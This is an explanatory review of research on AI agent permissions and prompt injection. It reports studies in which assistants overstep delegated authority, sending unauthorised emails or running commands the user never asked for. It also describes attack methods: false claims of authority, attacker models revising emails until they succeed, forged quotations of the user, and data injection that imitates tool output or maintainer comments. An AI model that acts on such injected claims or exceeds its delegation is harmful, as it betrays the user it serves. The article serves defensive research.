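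Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers each work on a coding task, and at some point replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

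This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands out of habit, though the testers may have cared less about the code than they would have about their own. It is weaker evidence that a classifier can replace a careful person, because Anthropic sells the product and the commands were obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded what the user had authorised, the classifier missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

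People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent that handled email, a calendar and a trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions to allow.

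| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passes doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Rules the user sets in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

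Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan recruited some participants only for this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The study's agent was also acting on its own initiative, whereas an attacker could make a harmful action look like part of the task.

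When participants saw every action, they blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's 18 prompts described each action in plain language and many deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. The studies differ in other ways, but this contrast suggests that a few clear questions protect users better than a long series of technical ones.

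Reports of actual damage show the same two problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files; a few reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

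### Who has to set the limits

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for security among everyone who builds, supplies or uses an agent. It expects developers, who build the underlying models, to assess the risks of likely uses and keep improving defences against prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool misuse. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, can run it in a sandbox, apply least privilege, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs. Websites and shops that agents visit may be able to detect what an agent is authorised to do.

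Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to give it. According to the brief, the possible damage grows with those permissions, and users need help to understand the risks and to withdraw permissions later. The brief recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

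The brief lists emerging practices but sets no penalties and no tests of whether a company has met its responsibilities. It also leaves some conflicts unresolved. For example, withdrawing every permission after each task would be safer but would make an agent less useful for a daily job such as updating a calendar from new emails.

Deployers probably have to do more of this work than users. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic, and the people running them mostly write software. Someone who just wants a schedule sent to the boss is unlikely to configure an agent more carefully. The company offering the calendar assistant could limit `email.write` to the user's saved contacts from the start, so users don't have to recognise the stranger's address in a permission prompt.

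## Attacks that contain no suspicious instruction

Suppose the developer doesn't limit `email.write` to saved contacts, and the stranger writes a calendar entry with no instruction in it. The entry only states that the user has agreed to share today's schedule with the meeting's organiser, and it gives the stranger's address. If the statement were true, a helpful assistant might well send the organiser a copy.

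*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data can't solve this problem. Useful agents have to act on outside statements, such as a message saying that a manager has approved a refund. The message contains no command for a defence to remove, and the agent needs the information to decide whether to pay.

Whether a sentence is an attack can also depend on what the user asked for. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent summarising the document should only mention the instruction, but an agent told to carry out the document's instructions should follow it. Tracking the source helps, since the same request may be legitimate from a co-worker but an attack from an outsider.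 But a co-worker can also be the attacker, and software can label a source wrongly, so Chang and colleagues conclude that some cases still need judgement.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Most patients expect their doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to their employer. Five parameters describe a flow, and the table applies them to the calendar example.

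| Parameter | Meaning | The email the user wants | The email the false approval leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | The user, through the assistant | The user, through the assistant |
| Receiver | Who gets it | The boss | The stranger, as the supposed organiser |
| Subject | Whom it is about | The user and the people they are meeting | The user and the people they are meeting |
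| Information type | What kind of information it is | Today's schedule | Today's schedule |
| Transmission principle | The condition that permits the flow | The user's request | An agreement the stranger invented |

The two emails can have identical text. They differ in the receiver and the transmission principle, and the assistant's only evidence about either is what the stranger claims.

The same analysis covers actions such as payments. An agent has to identify the parameters correctly and then judge whether the norms allow the action. An attacker can supply a false parameter, or leave the parameters alone and argue that the action is in the user's interest. Older attacks also fit this description. An attacker who imitates the developer's instructions misrepresents who sent them, and one who tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions claims authority they don't have.

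### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of business emails. One email in each pair claimed that somebody had already authorised the user's assistant to act. The other replaced that claim with a neutral clause, such as an invitation for the assistant to reply. The emails in a pair matched closely in length and tone, and both mentioned the assistant, so a defence couldn't identify the attack by that word.

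Two classifiers scored the emails. The researchers measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One classifier got 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and the other got 0.59. The researchers had deliberately left out the commands and odd phrases that such classifiers learn to recognise, so the result doesn't measure how well the classifiers detect cruder injections.

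They also tested SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to ignore instructions in outside text. The user asked only for a summary, so the assistant shouldn't have sent any replies.

| Model | Replied to neutral emails | Replied to emails claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

SecAlign-70B, the model with the security training, exceeded the user's request far more often than the base model. But the claim of authority raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points on either model. Most of the unwanted replies would probably have gone out without the claim, so this is better evidence that SecAlign-70B oversteps a narrow request than that it is vulnerable to false approvals.

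Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found another weakness in SecAlign-70B. Their injections do contain instructions, but the attacker's intended result looks like a normal answer. For example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and the attacker tries to make it say 11 a.m. With three attempts per task, attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal succeeded 3.2% of the time, while attacks aimed at a plausible wrong answer succeeded 36.7% of the time. Attacks that tried to add something harmful, such as the organiser's private phone number, succeeded 18.4% of the time. All seven models in the study were more vulnerable to closely related goals than to unrelated ones.

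### Revising the story until it works

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original emails got an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 scenarios. The researchers then had another copy of the same model revise the emails using a judge's comments on each attempt, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs per scenario. This attack succeeded in 145 scenarios (96.7%), and the attacker's first email was enough 61.4% of the time.

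Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email. The assistant had recognised that a plain claim of permission came from someone else, but it accepted the forged message as the user's own words. The best emails also worked on other models without changes.

| Assistant's model | Original emails | Emails revised against Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% |
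| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The test made the attacker's task easier in some ways. The assistant had instructions to send appropriate emails without asking the user first, and the attacker could read those instructions. Any unauthorised email counted as a success, including a routine confirmation that a team had attended a training course. The same models might be less likely to make an unauthorised bank transfer.

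Persuasion without any claim of permission was less effective and rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its rules by inventing a permission, so the researchers don't treat that figure as precise.

Assistants also misjudged what they had permission to do when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a permitted job and also to send an outsider a message the user hadn't approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. In a separate test, models carried out 30–36% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. After the models had seen examples of legitimate requests,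 the rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### The impossibility argument

Better training might fix many of these errors, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some actions are right if a claim is true and wrong if it is false.
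2. An attacker can make the false claim look exactly like the true one, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
3. The agent has to decide using only the information it has at that moment.

Suppose that on Monday the user really has agreed to share the schedule with a meeting's organiser, and on Tuesday the stranger has invented the agreement. If the assistant has the same information on both days, it must send the copy with the same probability, p. On Tuesday, p is the chance that the attack works. On Monday, 1 − p is the chance that the assistant wrongly refuses. The two error rates always add up to one:

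p + (1 − p) = 1

An assistant that falls for only 10% of these attacks must therefore refuse 90% of the matching genuine cases. Under any policy, at least one of these two error rates is 50% or more.

The argument was informal when the paper appeared in May 2026, and a revised version in November added this proof. The proof is simple and hard to dispute, so the important question is how often its premises hold. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that every agent has such a pair of cases.

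The second premise fails whenever the agent can check the claim before it acts. A refund agent, for example, could look for the approval in company records that customers can't edit and ignore what the customer says about it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that any verification method covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new situations. They don't prove this, so the "always" in the paper's title goes further than the theorem. Their answer is plausible for a general assistant that handles all of someone's email, but much less convincing for an agent with a few well-defined jobs, because a developer can list the facts that each action depends on.

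A policy can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose one in 100 claims of this kind is false and the assistant can't tell which. Believing them all would lead to one mistake, while rejecting them all would lead to 99. Believing them would be sensible for confirming a meeting, but not for transferring the user's savings. However, the share of false claims may rise, because attackers who learn that the assistant believes such claims will make more of them.

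OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist social engineering better than a person. Such a model might notice small inconsistencies in a false story, which would make it harder for an attacker to make the story indistinguishable from a true one. But if the true and false cases are identical, intelligence doesn't help, and a human assistant would face the same choice.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit, for software that rewrites prompts before they reach a model. If the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it can't make every output safe. This proof doesn't apply to a filter that can reject a prompt, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's applies to any policy that receives the same information in both cases.

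### Outside text that imitates trusted data

Some false claims are about facts that ordinary software already records, such as who created a calendar entry. The calendar program can give the assistant that name in a separate field. In agent data injection, the attacker's text imitates the layout of a tool's results, and the model mistakes part of it for trusted data. The assistant might then read a stranger's single entry as two entries, one of them apparently created by the user.

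*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary injected instructions with data injections on an agent running GPT-5.2 in a modified version of AgentDojo. The instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. The classifier Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 data injections. CaMeL's isolation alone let 25.0% succeed, because the quarantined model misread the data and passed on the attacker's values. The table compares defences that reduced the rate further or added little overhead.

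| Defence | Successful data injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent's permission rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

The researchers also demonstrated data injection against commercial products. They could make Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run harmful commands by posting comments that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. These agents ask for approval before running a command, but the explanation they showed the user repeated the model's mistake. In a similar attack on Claude's browser extension, the confirmation message didn't specify which button the agent was about to click.

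The impossibility argument doesn't apply to this attack, because software that reads the original data can tell a real field from an imitation. A developer can mark the real fields for the model by adding random characters that an attacker can't predict to their names. When Choi and colleagues tested this on models that only had to read data in a common format, it cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to 3% or less. It helped less in the full agent test because some attacks added a false item to a list, such as an extra bank transaction, and the agent included it in a total without checking its label. ChatGPT's Atlas browser already used random labels for the buttons on a page, and the button attack failed against it.

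### Auditing the evidence for an action

When an agent must rely on outside text, a defence can check whether that text justifies the action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing defences struggle to distinguish manipulation from legitimate responses to new information. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a defence for tasks that depend on outside text, such as a request to pay the latest electricity bill.

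ARGUS keeps a record of everything the agent reads and does, and of what led to what. In the calendar example, it could work like this:

1. A model turns the user's request into a few rules about the task, for instance that it consists of sending today's schedule to the boss.
2. When the calendar arrives, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. The stranger's claim is anomalous because nothing the assistant saw earlier supports it. The assistant can still read the passage.
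3. Before an action that changes anything, ARGUS traces each argument back to the text that supports it. The stranger's address comes only from the anomalous passage.
4. If an argument depends on anomalous text, a model checks whether the benign text would be enough by itself. Here it isn't.
5. Another check compares the whole action with the rules from the first step. ARGUS runs the action only if it passes both checks, and otherwise blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

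The email to the boss passes because the user's request supports the address and the genuine entries support the schedule. FIDES would label the whole calendar untrusted, while ARGUS lets some of the calendar's contents justify an action. This makes ARGUS more flexible, but a language model assigns its labels, so it can't offer the same guarantee as FIDES.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 40 tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, with eight types of attack on each. The agent and the checks both used GPT-4o-mini.

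| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Markers around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

Only MELON stopped more attacks than ARGUS, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. The agent used 24% more tokens with ARGUS than with no defence. Under attack, it completed only about a third of its tasks with ARGUS, slightly fewer than with no defence, so an attacker who just wants to disrupt the user's work could still do so.

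In an adaptive test, the benchmark's developers received ARGUS's full design and a record of how it had handled each attack. They rewrote the attacks, and the success rate rose to 5.9%. The low rate is encouraging, but they tested each final version only once, so the test was much milder than a search that keeps revising the attack text. The largest increase, from 2.5% to 15%, was for attacks in messages from other agents. Such messages often contain claims about what the user wants, which makes a false claim harder to recognise.

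### Checking the claim elsewhere

One of the rewritten attacks that beat ARGUS used a forged invoice. The invoice was the only evidence of where the money should go, so the attacker's account number appeared well supported. Weng and colleagues accept that ARGUS can't show that a document is genuine. They recommend using signed records, checking who issued a document and comparing it with other records.

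These checks use a separate channel, a source of evidence that the attacker can't write to. The calendar assistant could look for the supposed agreement in the user's sent mail, where a forged quotation wouldn't appear. Payment systems can build in a similar check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and sell, explains that the payment protocol AP2 records the user's intent separately from the payment, so software can verify that intent before any money moves.

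When an agent summarises or saves a claim, it also has to keep the record of whether anyone has verified it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summaries and saved notes often drop the warning that an authorisation is unverified, and that many models then approve the action. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data.

When no record exists, the assistant can ask the user, who knows whether they agreed to share the schedule. The question must show the real recipient. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared approval requests written by a deceived agent with requests that separate software built from the actual tool call. Language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's requests and 98% when they read the software's, though the study included no human approvers. In the calendar example,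 the user would see the stranger's address and not just a claim that the organiser was expecting a copy.
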